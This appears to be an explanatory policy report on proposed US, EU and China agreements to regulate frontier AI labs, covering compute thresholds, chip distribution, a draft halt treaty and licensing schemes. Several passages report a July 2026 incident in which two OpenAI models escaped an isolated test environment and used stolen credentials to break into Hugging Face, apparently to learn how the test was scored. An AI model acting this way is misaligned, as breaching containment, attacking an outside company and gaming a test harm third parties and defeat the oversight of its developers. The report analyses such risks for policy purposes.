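# Proposals for an agreement among the United States, the European Union and China to regulate frontier AI labs

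## What is being proposed, and why these three powers?

Under an agreement to regulate frontier AI labs, the United States, the European Union and China would commit to limit or supervise the companies that build the most capable AI models. No such agreement exists. Researchers, campaigners and, more recently, the labs' own staff have proposed versions ranging from a ban on training models more capable than today's to a channel for governments to warn each other of accidents. The United States and China have opened a dialogue on the subject but have done little more so far.

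### Labs, chips and computation

A frontier lab is a company or state body that trains AI models at or near the limit of current capability. The American ones include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. China has technology giants such as Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance and a handful of start-ups, including DeepSeek and Zhipu, according to *China's AI runs on American chips*, a briefing from the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours. That makes about a dozen organisations, and this small number is much of the reason anyone thinks governments could enforce an agreement.

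To train a model, a lab has computers adjust the model's internal numbers over and over until it predicts its training data well. The size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations it takes, counted in FLOP (one FLOP is one operation). Anyone who knows the hardware can estimate the total. Nvidia's H100 chip performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision usual in training. Ten thousand H100s running for thirty days (2.6 million seconds) at 40% of that speed perform 10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2.6 million, or about 10²⁵ FLOP. That is the level at which the EU's AI Act begins to class a model as a systemic risk. The H100 is the usual unit of comparison, so analysts convert the capacity of clusters built from other chips into H100-equivalents.

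Most proposals set a compute threshold somewhere on this scale and regulate anything above it. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed the proposals made since 2023 and found two justifications for using a threshold. One is that models tend to become more capable as labs use more computation to train them, so a threshold works as a first filter for models that might be dangerous. Some researchers distrust this pattern because it is an observed regularity, not a law of nature.

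The other, practical justification is that chips are physical objects, so inspectors can find and count them and governments can withhold them. No one can count algorithms in the same way. Very few firms make AI chips, too. Stanford University's AI institute reports that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates almost every leading AI chip and that Nvidia accounts for over 60% of the world's AI computing capacity (Stanford HAI, 2026).

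### The danger, and the summer of 2026

The proposals address two dangers, misuse and loss of control. Misuse means using AI to carry out cyber attacks or to make biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. Loss of control means that humans can no longer direct or stop an AI system. Scholefield and colleagues leave out job losses, inequality and environmental damage because the proposals they reviewed do not address them.

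Concern about loss of control centres on misalignment and recursive self-improvement. A system is misaligned when its goals or behaviour diverge from what its developers intended, and the divergence may stay hidden until somebody gives the system more autonomy. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems take over the work of designing and training their own successors, with each generation perhaps building the next faster than people could. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that researchers inside the labs worry most about the two together, because a fault that nobody noticed in one generation could pass into the next before anyone had time to look.

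Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November 2026 that it was "hard to imagine a world where humanity maintains control" over a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people, as quoted in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. As an executive who sells the technology, Wang has some reason to emphasize its power, but less reason to invite regulation. Experts disagree about how likely such a loss of control is and how soon it could happen.

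A government could regulate its own labs without an international agreement. The main argument for acting jointly is that a state that restrains its labs alone fears handing the lead to one that does not. There is also a practical argument, since the chip supply chain crosses borders and so would the harm.

For several years this was largely a matter for specialists and for summits that ended in broad principles. Then, in July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research system, had broken out of an isolated environment during a cybersecurity test. They reached the open internet through a previously unknown vulnerability and used stolen credentials to enter the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nolan says the purpose was to steal the answers to the test. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models,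 concluded in its *Brief independent investigation* of August 2026 that the attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the test's scorer worked. On either account, no one had authorised an attack on an outside company, and Hugging Face contained it days before OpenAI traced the activity to its own testing. In late July, within days of OpenAI's disclosure, more than 1,200 employees of leading labs, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately slow AI development, but does not ask any company to slow down now. By mid-September fear of catastrophic risk had put AI at the top of the agenda for the coming meeting between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). Ten days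 later Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed calls by world leaders at the United Nations to rein in the race. Nolan connects the intrusion with the employees' statement, and it is plausible to infer from the dates that the intrusion also influenced the presidents.

### Treaty, declaration, pledge

An agreement could take several legal forms, which differ considerably in what they require. A treaty creates duties under international law, so a state that ratifies it and then ignores it is in breach, even if no court can make it comply. Campaigners tend to have the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 in mind.

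In November 2026 the United States and nine partners, including the United Kingdom, Japan and India, signed a political declaration on protecting AI supply chains. They pledged to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive technology, but the declaration is not legally binding. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) lists neither the EU nor China among the signatories, and China's foreign ministry responded by complaining about closed and exclusive groupings.

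Voluntary pledges usually come from companies. On 29 September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that asks each company to have internal controls, a safety team, independent audits or evaluations, and a board committee to follow up on the findings. Trump called it morally binding, but IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap* points out that it contains no requirement the federal government could enforce. On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or SI, in their correspondence, so American statements since then use "SI" to mean AI of any kind.

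### What each power brings

The most often cited figures for shares of AI computing capacity are 75% for the United States, 15% for China and 5% for the EU. They appear in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, a November 2025 memo by Abecassis, Barry and colleagues. Its chart for October 2025 shows about 1,079,000 H100-equivalents in the United States, 231,000 in China and 79,000 in the other six G7 countries together. The American and Chinese percentages come from a count of known chip clusters that Epoch AI, a research institute, dates to May 2025. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) describes the count in detail.

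That count is based on a small sample. The capacities in the chart add up to about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, while Stanford HAI puts the world total at 17.1 million. The proportions could still be about right. The European figure calls for the most caution, because three of the six countries included in the 79,000 (Japan, Canada and the United Kingdom) are outside the EU, and it leaves out several EU members that have clusters but are not in the G7.

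A newer count, published in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* in October 2026, uses customs records and domestic chip production. It puts 72% of the AI computing capacity added since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. The American lead is widening. The United States accounted for 78% of the capacity acquired in the first half of 2026, according to a Taiwanese press report on the same data, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). Epoch AI's headline figures do not list the EU separately, so the 5% figure from 2025 is still the one in use.

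China's share is the hardest to measure. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into the country by the end of 2025, and its middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total. 80,000 Hours puts the American advantage over China at 16 to 1, while the customs count implies roughly 7 to 1 and the older cluster count 5 to 1, but the ranking is the same in all three.

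An agreement that includes the United States would cover most of what it is meant to regulate. A rule binding five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) would reach 71% of the world's AI computing capacity, by Epoch AI's estimate for the end of 2025. That figure is an imperfect measure of the rule's reach over the top labs, because Epoch AI also finds that a large part of this capacity is used for other work. The US government has also shown that it can hold back a model. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic had to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers.

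China matters mainly because its labs are close behind American ones. 80,000 Hours reports that across dozens of tests, China's best models score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier. Most Chinese companies also publish their best models for anyone to download. An agreement without China would therefore exclude the one country whose labs could soon reach whatever level the American labs had stopped at. How soon would depend on China's supply of chips, which is weak. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's main domestic supplier, to produce less than 4% as much computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026.

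The EU has very little frontier AI of its own to regulate. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Tech race* lists only one European model, Large 4 from the French company Mistral, among the world's 64 best. GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren't* cites an Oxford count of AI computing hubs in which American companies run 87, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six. The EU's influence comes from its binding law on advanced models, a market that American labs want to sell in, and the Dutch firm ASML, which dominates extreme ultraviolet lithography, a process that makers of the most advanced chips depend on. But the Netherlands supplied 21% of China's imports of chip-making machinery in 2024, while Japan supplied 30%, so influence over the chip supply chain does not by itself explain why the EU is included and Japan is not.

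### Who would sign

None of the best-known drafts names exactly the United States, the EU and China as its parties, though a more obscure one may. The term "three-power agreement" describes where the labs, the chips and the law are, and its meaning depends on the kind of proposal.

Proposals to halt development center on the United States and China. In the most detailed draft, the two countries lead a coalition that other states then join. The EU would be one of those states, important mainly because it is home to ASML and could keep forbidden projects off its own territory. Some campaigners would accept a treaty between the United States and China alone. In November 2026, protesters outside OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco demanded that the two countries sign a treaty banning superintelligence, as Head Topics' *Manifestations Stop The AI Race* reports.

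A pact between only the United States and China would leave a gap if Europe began developing frontier models itself. Abecassis and colleagues want this to happen, and propose that mid-sized economies pool their chips, researchers and data to build frontier models outside American and Chinese control. They think this is feasible within a few years but concede that keeping up would probably take much more investment. If they are right, a halt agreement would need Europe's consent as well as its machinery.

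Licensing agreements let development continue under supervision. The EU looks more like an equal in these agreements because it already has a law and an office to apply it. The treaty that Scholefield and colleagues recommend would require audits of models above a compute threshold. An international network of AI safety institutes (government bodies that test advanced models) would oversee the audits and have the authority to pause development. Their early 2025 list of places with such an institute includes the United States, the EU, the United Kingdom, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada, but not China, so the drafters of a licensing agreement would have to work out China's place in it.

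The narrower pacts would require less and involve fewer governments. The United States and China have discussed a mechanism for notifying each other of serious AI incidents, but it was not yet operational as of mid-November 2026 and does not include the EU. Pacing, the deliberate slowing of AI progress so that safety work can keep up, may begin with companies rather than governments. In late 2026 OpenAI proposed that developers agree on a series of capability thresholds and show adequate safeguards before they pass each one, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. OpenAI suggested measuring progress partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. A treaty could later incorporate such a standard, but as proposed it would bind only the companies that chose to adopt it.

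These families overlap. Tolga Bilge's draft treaty, which Scholefield and colleagues review, allows only a joint international laboratory to train above one threshold and bans all training above a higher one.

| Family | What it would do | Who the parties would be | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt agreement | Forbid the training of more capable models until stated conditions are met | The United States and China first; the EU and others join | The ban on superintelligence that the San Francisco protesters demanded |
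| Licensing agreement | Allow large models only with an authority's approval | A wider group of states with safety institutes, the EU among them; China's place is open | The conditional treaty of Scholefield and colleagues |
| Narrower pact on pacing or incidents | Slow progress at agreed points, or oblige the parties to warn each other of accidents | The United States and China for incidents; at first perhaps only the labs for pacing | The planned US–China notification mechanism; OpenAI's capability thresholds |

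## What would an agreement to halt more powerful AI contain?

The fullest published text of a halt agreement is a draft of fifteen articles by four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards superintelligence as a likely cause of human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) includes a commentary and a list of precedents, mostly from arms control, for each article. The researchers describe their numbers as guesses and leave many details to annexes that negotiators would write. Scher and colleagues made the same case in a shorter version, without the treaty text, at a 2026 conference on safe and ethical AI.

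Article I commits each party not to develop or deploy artificial superintelligence (ASI), a hypothetical AI far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual work, and to stop anyone on its territory from doing so. Because nobody knows which step would produce ASI, the parties also give up activities that bring it materially closer. Article II defines ASI as AI that "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". No court could test a model against that definition in advance, so the article presumes that anyone who exceeds the treaty's limits without permission is trying to build ASI.

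The draft mainly addresses the danger of losing control of AI. Scher and colleagues believe that nobody knows how to make a superintelligence share human aims and that the labs will not find out in time. They cite a common expert estimate of around a 10% chance that AI causes human extinction and argue that even this is unacceptable. Readers who think the chance is far lower will find much of the draft out of proportion to the risk.

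### Who would run it

Article III gives control to an Executive Council whose first members are the United States and China. The Council sets policy and appoints the head of a Coalition Technical Body, which tracks chips, reviews training runs and classifies research. Every decision to act needs the consent of both governments, and either can veto what the Technical Body does. Surprise inspections also need both governments' consent, so either could block an inspection of its own sites. Each would still have its own intelligence services, and the Technical Body would have to share everything it learned with both governments.

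The Council has only two members because no agreement would work without the two leading countries, and because two members can change the rules faster than twenty. It could admit others if both agreed. It could also invite selected governments to join its debates and see sensitive information, though the text gives them no vote.

A pact between only the United States and China would not hold for long. If the United States paused alone, Chinese labs, which are about six months behind, would soon catch up. If both countries paused, Scher and colleagues expect that someone else would catch up within a couple of years. They therefore want almost every state to join, and the main inducement is access to AI chips. Members could normally buy these chips, but other states normally could not. States that still refused to join could face sanctions.

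Taiwan needs separate treatment because of its chip factories and its disputed political status. The suggested model is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Taiwan is not a party to that treaty but considers itself bound by its principles, and it admits international inspectors under an arrangement that includes the United States.

### Training runs and chips

Article IV forbids training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the EU AI Act's systemic-risk threshold. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a lab must give the Technical Body access to its training code and data and use only methods from an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors must both be at the site and approve the run in writing before it starts. Smaller runs need no permission.

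Checking these limits requires knowing where the chips are. Article V therefore requires every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a declared and monitored facility. Owners keep their chips, and inspectors can visit large data centres where they are, but the owner of a small cluster might have to move it to a bigger site and use it remotely, as cloud customers already do. Sixteen H100s would take about two years to reach the strict threshold, so anyone using a cluster too small to declare would struggle to break the ban.

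The timetable looks unrealistic. Article V gives each party 120 days to find and gather all of these clusters. Under the plan in an appendix, authorities would be monitoring clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day and those above 100 by day 100, but would take about two years to find the smallest. The delay might do little harm, since the largest clusters hold most of the chips. But a country with many small clusters would probably be in breach of the treaty after 120 days.

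Articles VI and VII extend the monitoring to newly made chips and to how chips are used. A factory that inspectors cannot monitor has to stop making AI chips, and operators have to switch off hardware if the Technical Body cannot verify its use. The Council may also cap annual chip production. A cap would keep countries from stockpiling chips and so shortening their breakout time, the time they would need to train a forbidden model after leaving or breaking the agreement.

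### What people could still do with AI

People could continue to use the AI they already have. The main permitted use of monitored chips is inference, or running a finished model, and Scher and colleagues give existing versions of ChatGPT as an example. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models already exceeded the strict threshold, and anyone can download many of them. The draft doesn't try to recall these models, but it limits how much further training they may receive. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, climate modelling and medical diagnosis, could continue. The Technical Body could also approve a training run above the strict threshold for a purpose it considered safe, such as self-driving cars.

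Scher and colleagues would leave existing models in use because they judged in August 2025 that these did not obviously seem capable of substantially advancing the creation of superintelligence. If a model can do AI research, controlling training is not enough, because people could make progress by running the model. Scher and colleagues accept that an agreement would then need controls on inference too, which would be more invasive and might not work. Their judgement predates the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. That incident involved hacking, not AI research, so it does not show that the judgement was wrong, but negotiators could not rely only on an assessment of models from 2025.

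### Why the draft forbids research

Article VIII would restrict research into better methods for training general-purpose AI, methods for training across scattered chips, advances in making AI chips, and faster or more efficient chip designs. Researchers could continue some of this work if they reported it. Governments would have to prohibit the rest and could not fund, teach or publish it.

Scher and colleagues say restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they think a limit on training would fail without such restrictions. They rely on an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train when the treaty begins would take 10²⁴ ÷ 3⁴, or about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP, four years later. Sixteen H100s, which nobody would have to declare, could do that in about nine days. Inspectors would have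 to look for smaller and smaller clusters, and eventually for home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try.

Progress can also be sudden. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, equivalent to roughly two years of ordinary progress. Another such advance could come with little warning. Someone might also find a very different approach that needs far fewer chips, in which case monitoring large clusters would no longer reveal who was building dangerous AI.

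This is a good argument against relying on a fixed limit, but the threefold rate may not continue under a halt. Labs test new methods by training models, so a ban on large training runs might slow the improvement in methods even without a ban on research. How much it would slow is unknown, and Scher and colleagues do not want to depend on a slowdown.

### Why the limits are low, and how they could change

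Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit models by their abilities, but they limit training computation instead because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. For the same reason, nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous. Too low a limit would deprive people of useful products, while too high a limit could lead to an irreversible catastrophe. They therefore chose a figure slightly below the scale of models near the frontier in August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3. This leaves some room for improvements in training methods before the treaty takes effect, and for any that occur despite the research ban. They note that countries have accepted limits below their existing levels before, as when the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required the naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships.

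This reasoning supports caution but not any particular number, since it would support a limit of 10²³ FLOP almost equally well. There is slightly more evidence at the lower end, because models trained with about 10²² FLOP have so far appeared harmless.

The rules could change as evidence accumulates. The Technical Body would test models trained within the limits to see what a given amount of computation can now produce. In an emergency, its Director-General could immediately change the thresholds, the permitted cluster size or the boundaries of banned research, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it. Amendments to the articles would take effect once the Council's members agreed. Other parties could suggest amendments and attend a review conference every three years.

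Scher and colleagues think that requiring consensus to change the limits would help protect them from pressure to relax them. The same requirement would also make the limits harder to tighten. If training methods improved despite the research ban, an unchanged limit would allow more capable models every year, and a single veto could block a lower limit.

The treaty has no end date, and the halt might last for decades. The conditions for lifting it might include several years of success in solving problems with keeping AI under human control, broad agreement that the methods would work on a superintelligence, and strong protection against misuse. Governments could add other conditions, such as a plan for dealing with mass unemployment.

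### What its authors concede

In November 2025 Scher and colleagues thought their proposal would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately, but they accepted that better training methods would weaken it. They also saw early signs that labs could make models more capable by using more computation to run them, which a limit on training does not prevent. Allowing chips to exist also shortens breakout time, which is how long a country that abandoned the agreement would need to build more powerful AI. If governments dismantled the chips and their supply chain, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild, but the world would lose the benefits of existing AI. Scher and colleagues did not think the extra safety was clearly worth that loss.

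Proponents also acknowledge that the United States would give up its lead, inspections could expose secrets, and industry and financial markets would suffer losses.

The most serious problem is political. Scher and colleagues think neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough in 2025 to agree to a halt, and they expect that to change only if leaders come to believe the danger is extreme. They also describe a hypothetical path to an agreement that begins with much smaller steps, though they do not recommend it as a plan. The two presidents would first issue a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyber attacks on critical infrastructure. The two governments would then set up secure communication channels and give each other advance notice of large training runs. After that they would test verification (the methods for checking that each side complies),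 and only then make the full agreement. The incident-notification mechanism that the two governments have discussed would fit the second stage.

### Two other designs

An earlier draft treaty for a global compute cap is much shorter. It has the same upper limit but applies it to possessing and using models as well as developing them, so many models now in daily use would become illegal. Below the cap, developers of large models would have to show that they had adequate safeguards, such as outside audits. Any state could join, and the treaty would take effect after two states ratified it. Its parties would then negotiate to create an international agency to enforce it. Unlike the later draft, the treaty also requires governments to rehearse emergency plans for stopping a dangerous training run.

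In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) focus more on the means of carrying out a halt, which they call a "Compute Pause Button", than on treaty language. They would control computation in three ways. Technical controls would be built into the hardware, for example a chip that stops after a set number of operations until an authority renews its licence. Tracing would follow chips and their components from factory to user and require cloud companies to check who their large customers are. Regulation would set export controls and production quotas. For each measure, they specify who makes the rule, how authorities enforce it and how they check compliance. Some of the hardware does not exist yet, and they expect the most secure version to need several years of research.

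| | Scher and colleagues | Earlier compute-cap treaty | Al Ramiah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Full treaty text with commentary | Short treaty text | Policy framework |
| Control | The United States and China, with a technical body | All parties, later an agency | International bodies and national regulators |
| Research on better training methods | Restricted or prohibited | Allowed | Allowed |
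| Response to better methods | Ban the research; adjust limits if necessary | Review the cap at least once a year | An expert panel revises the limit |

The most important difference is in how they deal with better training methods. Under both alternatives, researchers can keep improving the methods while officials keep lowering the limit. This avoids policing research, but if improvement continues at the rate Scher and colleagues cite, the limit will eventually cover computers that individuals own. The choice is partly whether to monitor researchers now or many more computers later. A government that expected a halt to last only two or three years could reasonably do without the research ban, but some restriction on research seems hard to avoid if the halt is to last decades.

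### Objections and replies

Scher and colleagues raise several objections to their own draft, including that it bans too much for too long. They reply that both computation and better methods make AI more capable, so if only one were restricted, AI could still advance through the other. They agree that a five-year halt might reduce the danger substantially but fear it would not be enough, and they add that leaders could always end a longer halt early. They also doubt that labs could shorten the halt by having AI solve the safety problem, because the first systems able to try might fail or be untrustworthy.

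The research ban covers chip design and manufacture as well as AI, and the Technical Body could extend it to other fields, such as brain-inspired AI. This makes it harder to accept Scher and colleagues' description of the ban as narrow, and they themselves say that it may have to be "somewhat broad within AI".

The ban would also put researchers under surveillance. American and Chinese officials could interview them, monitor where they work and place auditors inside former AI labs. Scher and colleagues argue that the methods should be non-invasive and that few people are involved. They estimate that the leading companies have about 5,000 technical staff, based on the contributor lists for six models and an allowance for companies that publish no list. They also cite American law, under which some nuclear information is secret from the moment anyone creates it, even outside government. It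 is unclear whether that rule violates freedom of speech, since the government dropped a 1979 case that might have settled the question. Surveillance would work worst against a few people developing an unfamiliar approach on ordinary computers, which chip monitoring would also miss.

Another objection is that the agreement would help authoritarian governments, since it centralises computing and tracks researchers. Scher and colleagues answer that the present course is more dangerous, because between one and ten people might control a superintelligence. Governments could also limit the new powers by law. The comparison would persuade only someone who thinks superintelligence is likely to arrive soon without an agreement.

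The stated reason for giving the United States and China so much control is that they already dominate AI and that the Council can expand. This explains why the two countries might insist on the arrangement, but it gives other governments little reason to like it. Inspectors from the two countries could refuse a medium-sized training run in any member country, while no other country could refuse an American or Chinese one.

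### What place it leaves the EU

The draft is written for states and gives the EU no role of its own, so as it stands France, Germany and the other members would join individually. Mistral would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors for any training run between the two thresholds. New training above the strict threshold would be illegal without a special exemption, so the AI Act's rules on systemic risk would apply mainly to models that already existed.

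Europe would also lose control over ASML's lithography machines, its most valuable contribution to the chip supply chain. Under Article VI, every sale of equipment for making AI chips needs the Council's consent, even when buyer and seller are both in countries that have joined. Either the United States or China could therefore stop ASML from selling a machine to a factory in Germany. By comparison, Al Ramiah and colleagues list the EU, the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan among the powers that might allocate chip production quotas, but leave out China.

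The draft leaves European governments a way to gain more influence. Scher and colleagues expect the Council may admit states with significant power or particular leverage over AI, and they leave its final membership to negotiation. The Netherlands has such leverage through ASML, and France is a permanent member of the UN Security Council, whose members, they say, will join only if the agreement serves their interests. But once European states had signed, they could join the agreement's Council only if both the United States and China consented, so they would have to bargain for a seat before signing.

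## How would a licensing agreement work?

Under a licensing agreement, labs could keep building larger models with an authority's approval. Four designs cover most of the range of proposals. ControlAI, a campaign group that wants governments to prevent superintelligence, proposes a licensing regulator in every country. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* has an American edition and one for other governments. Both have the same main prohibitions as *A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan by Andrea Miotti, Tolga Bilge and colleagues to keep anyone from building superintelligence for twenty years.

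In *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute proposes requirements that would become stricter as models become more capable. The conditional treaty proposed by Scholefield and colleagues relies on audits by AI safety institutes, which could decide that a lab must pause. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) starts with national rules and adds an international agency and an agreement on who may buy advanced chips.

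ControlAI and Aguirre would license some models and forbid others outright, so at the top of the scale their schemes work like a halt.

### From training plan to release

Suppose an American lab plans to train a model on 100,000 H100s for ninety days. At 40% of the chips' full speed, the run would use about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. All four designs would almost certainly apply to a run that large, but it is below Aguirre's absolute limit.

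Under ControlAI's American scheme, the lab would apply for a training licence to a new agency built out of the US AI safety institute. The president would nominate the agency's commissioners and the Senate would confirm them, with neither party holding more than a bare majority. The lab would have to submit a detailed plan for managing the model's risks, including how to shut it down. The data centre would need its own licence, like any site with more than about 100 H100 chips, and its owner would have to track the hardware and check who the customers were.

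Aguirre would also base the requirements on three properties of the model: autonomy (carrying out long tasks without much human oversight), generality (handling tasks nobody trained it for) and intelligence (matching human experts at what it does best). Under Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes*, a lab would only have to register a model that was strong in two of these. If the model was strong in all three, which is Aguirre's definition of artificial general intelligence, a national authority would have to approve the lab's safety and security plan before training began. Aguirre counts GPT-4 as strong in generality alone. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 would probably count as strong in all three.

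The lab has to apply before the model exists, so the authority would have to guess the tier from the lab's previous models. Aguirre partly addresses this problem with a limit on computation, which applies whatever the model can do. He includes the computation used to produce the training data. If the lab used an older model to write some of that data, the computation used to train the older model would count towards the new model's total.

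Belfield expects the approval process to develop in stages. At first the lab would only notify its government of the planned run. Later it would submit a safety case, a structured argument that the risks are acceptably low, with evidence about the model's expected abilities, the lab's security and its plans for testing. Eventually the lab might need a regulator's approval for the run, as is already required for rocket launches and some dangerous biological experiments. Security could be the hardest part of the application. Belfield cites a RAND scale of five security levels and says that in 2024 no company had reached level three, where a lab could probably keep out criminal gangs.

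Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty that would regulate training while it is under way, rather than require a licence to start it. Public institutes would test the unfinished model at intervals they had approved, with enough access to examine its internal workings. Accredited private auditors would check the lab's security, risk management procedures and safety culture. If an institute found the risk unacceptable, the government would have to make the lab pause. The institutes would therefore depend on governments to enforce their decisions, and a government that valued its leading lab might be slow to do so.

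Aguirre would require the most evidence for release. A model strong in all three properties would need a safety case guaranteeing that the risk of major harm stayed below an authorised level. It would also need a shutdown mechanism that users could not remove, and the lab would have to show that people could control the model and that it resisted malicious use. A model strong in only two properties would need approval from the national authorities wherever people can use it. Most Chinese labs publish downloadable models, which people can use anywhere, so on a literal reading every country would have to approve any that were strong in two properties.

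After independent tests, Belfield's regulator would decide whether a model could be released, and could ask for more tests, better safeguards or further training. ControlAI would require a separate application licence for products built on the model. Developers would declare each product's purpose, and approval would be automatic if the product added no significant abilities.

| Design | Before training | During training | Before release | Who could stop the model |
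|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | National regulator approves a risk plan | Regulator monitors development | Regulator licenses each application | A board within the regulator |
| Aguirre | National authority registers the run or approves a safety plan | Lab reports computation | National authorities approve a safety case | National authorities, or a court |
| Scholefield and colleagues | No approval needed | Safety institutes test the model | Institutes must find the risk acceptable | Institutes decide and governments enforce |
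| Belfield | Regulator receives notice, and later a safety case to approve | Data centres report usage; evaluators test the model | Regulator decides on independent tests | National regulator |

The penalties also differ. ControlAI would let regulators revoke licences, delete AI systems and prosecute developers. One of its prohibitions covers systems that escape their designated environment, so OpenAI could have lost its licence over the July 2026 intrusion. Aguirre relies more on lawsuits, at least until regulators are ready. Developers of the most dangerous systems would be liable for any harm even if they had not been careless, and executives could be personally liable for gross negligence. A developer could face only ordinary liability if it showed that its system was weak, narrow, passive or safe. Courts could order a halt before any harm occurred.

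ControlAI would also forbid AI systems from improving other AI systems. The hypothetical lab might break this rule immediately if it used its previous model to help build the new one. A reader of *A Narrow Path* objected that the rule would be either too unpopular to adopt or too weak to matter. The plan's defenders answered that the rule covers only systems that developers find by mathematical optimisation, not code that people write. Another reader pointed out that this still seems to cover nearly every useful AI system, including ChatGPT.

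### What evidence would be enough?

All four designs depend on evidence that nobody yet knows how to produce reliably. Evaluations, the tests of what a model can do, give different results when testers reword the questions, and no one can list every way a model might cause harm. Scholefield and colleagues report that the UK institute itself believes evaluations cannot certify a system as safe.

Much therefore depends on whether officials must show that a model is dangerous or its developer must show that it is safe. Luca Righetti, whose argument Scholefield and colleagues describe, assumes that the burden of proof will fall on officials. A model that does badly on a test of dangerous knowledge is probably safe in that respect, but one that does well may still be harmless, since answering questions about biology is easier than helping a novice make a weapon. He suggests tests whose results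 would convince almost anyone, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts can make a bioweapon with the model's help. Miotti and Akash Wasil would put the burden on the developer, as regulators do in other dangerous industries.

A licensing agreement turns into a halt if labs must prove safety to a standard that nobody can meet, while most models will pass if the regulator must prove danger. The US nuclear regulator can set a goal of less than one chance in 10,000 per year of damage to a reactor's core, because engineers can estimate that chance. No one can make a comparable estimate for a frontier model. For now, a lab can argue in its safety case that a model lacks some dangerous ability, but this will become harder to argue as models improve.

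The July 2026 intrusion also shows why approval at release is not enough. One of the models involved had not been released, so a regulator that waited for the release application would have acted too late. Evaluations during training would happen earlier, but they would need secure facilities because testing a dangerous model is itself risky.

### Who would issue the licence?

An agreement could have one international body make licensing decisions, leave them to national regulators that follow common standards, or only require countries to accept each other's test results.

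None of the four designs would have a single international body license each model. Of the four, Aguirre's comes closest, since he suggests that international agencies might review safety cases. The halt treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues comes closer still, because inspectors from its Technical Body would approve medium-sized training runs. A single licensor could apply the same standard everywhere, and no government could quietly favour its own labs. But American and Chinese labs would each have to show their most valuable secrets to an organisation with staff from the other country.

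The more common proposal is for each government to license its own labs under common standards, with an international body checking that governments apply the rules. Belfield models this body on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sets safeguards for nuclear material, inspects facilities and promotes peaceful uses of nuclear energy. His International AI Agency would set standards, monitor labs and data centres, and help other countries benefit from frontier AI. Robert Trager and colleagues would have an international organisation certify countries instead of inspecting companies. To be certified, a country would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified countries.

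Belfield proposes enforcing the AI agency's standards through a Secure Chips Agreement, whose members would refuse to export large quantities of advanced AI chips to any country that did not meet them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly restricts exports of nuclear material to states that do not accept IAEA safeguards. A country could not evade the restriction for long by stockpiling chips, because they go out of date within a few years. The agreement would need only a handful of active members, because a few countries control the hardest steps in making the chips.

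Belfield accepts that excluded countries would have more reason to smuggle chips, make their own or find methods that need fewer of them. In 2024 he considered smuggling relatively small, which is hard to accept given Epoch AI's later estimate that smuggled chips account for about a third of China's computing capacity. Countries such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might also resent an agreement that allowed only some states to have frontier AI. Many governments have made a similar complaint about the nuclear treaty.

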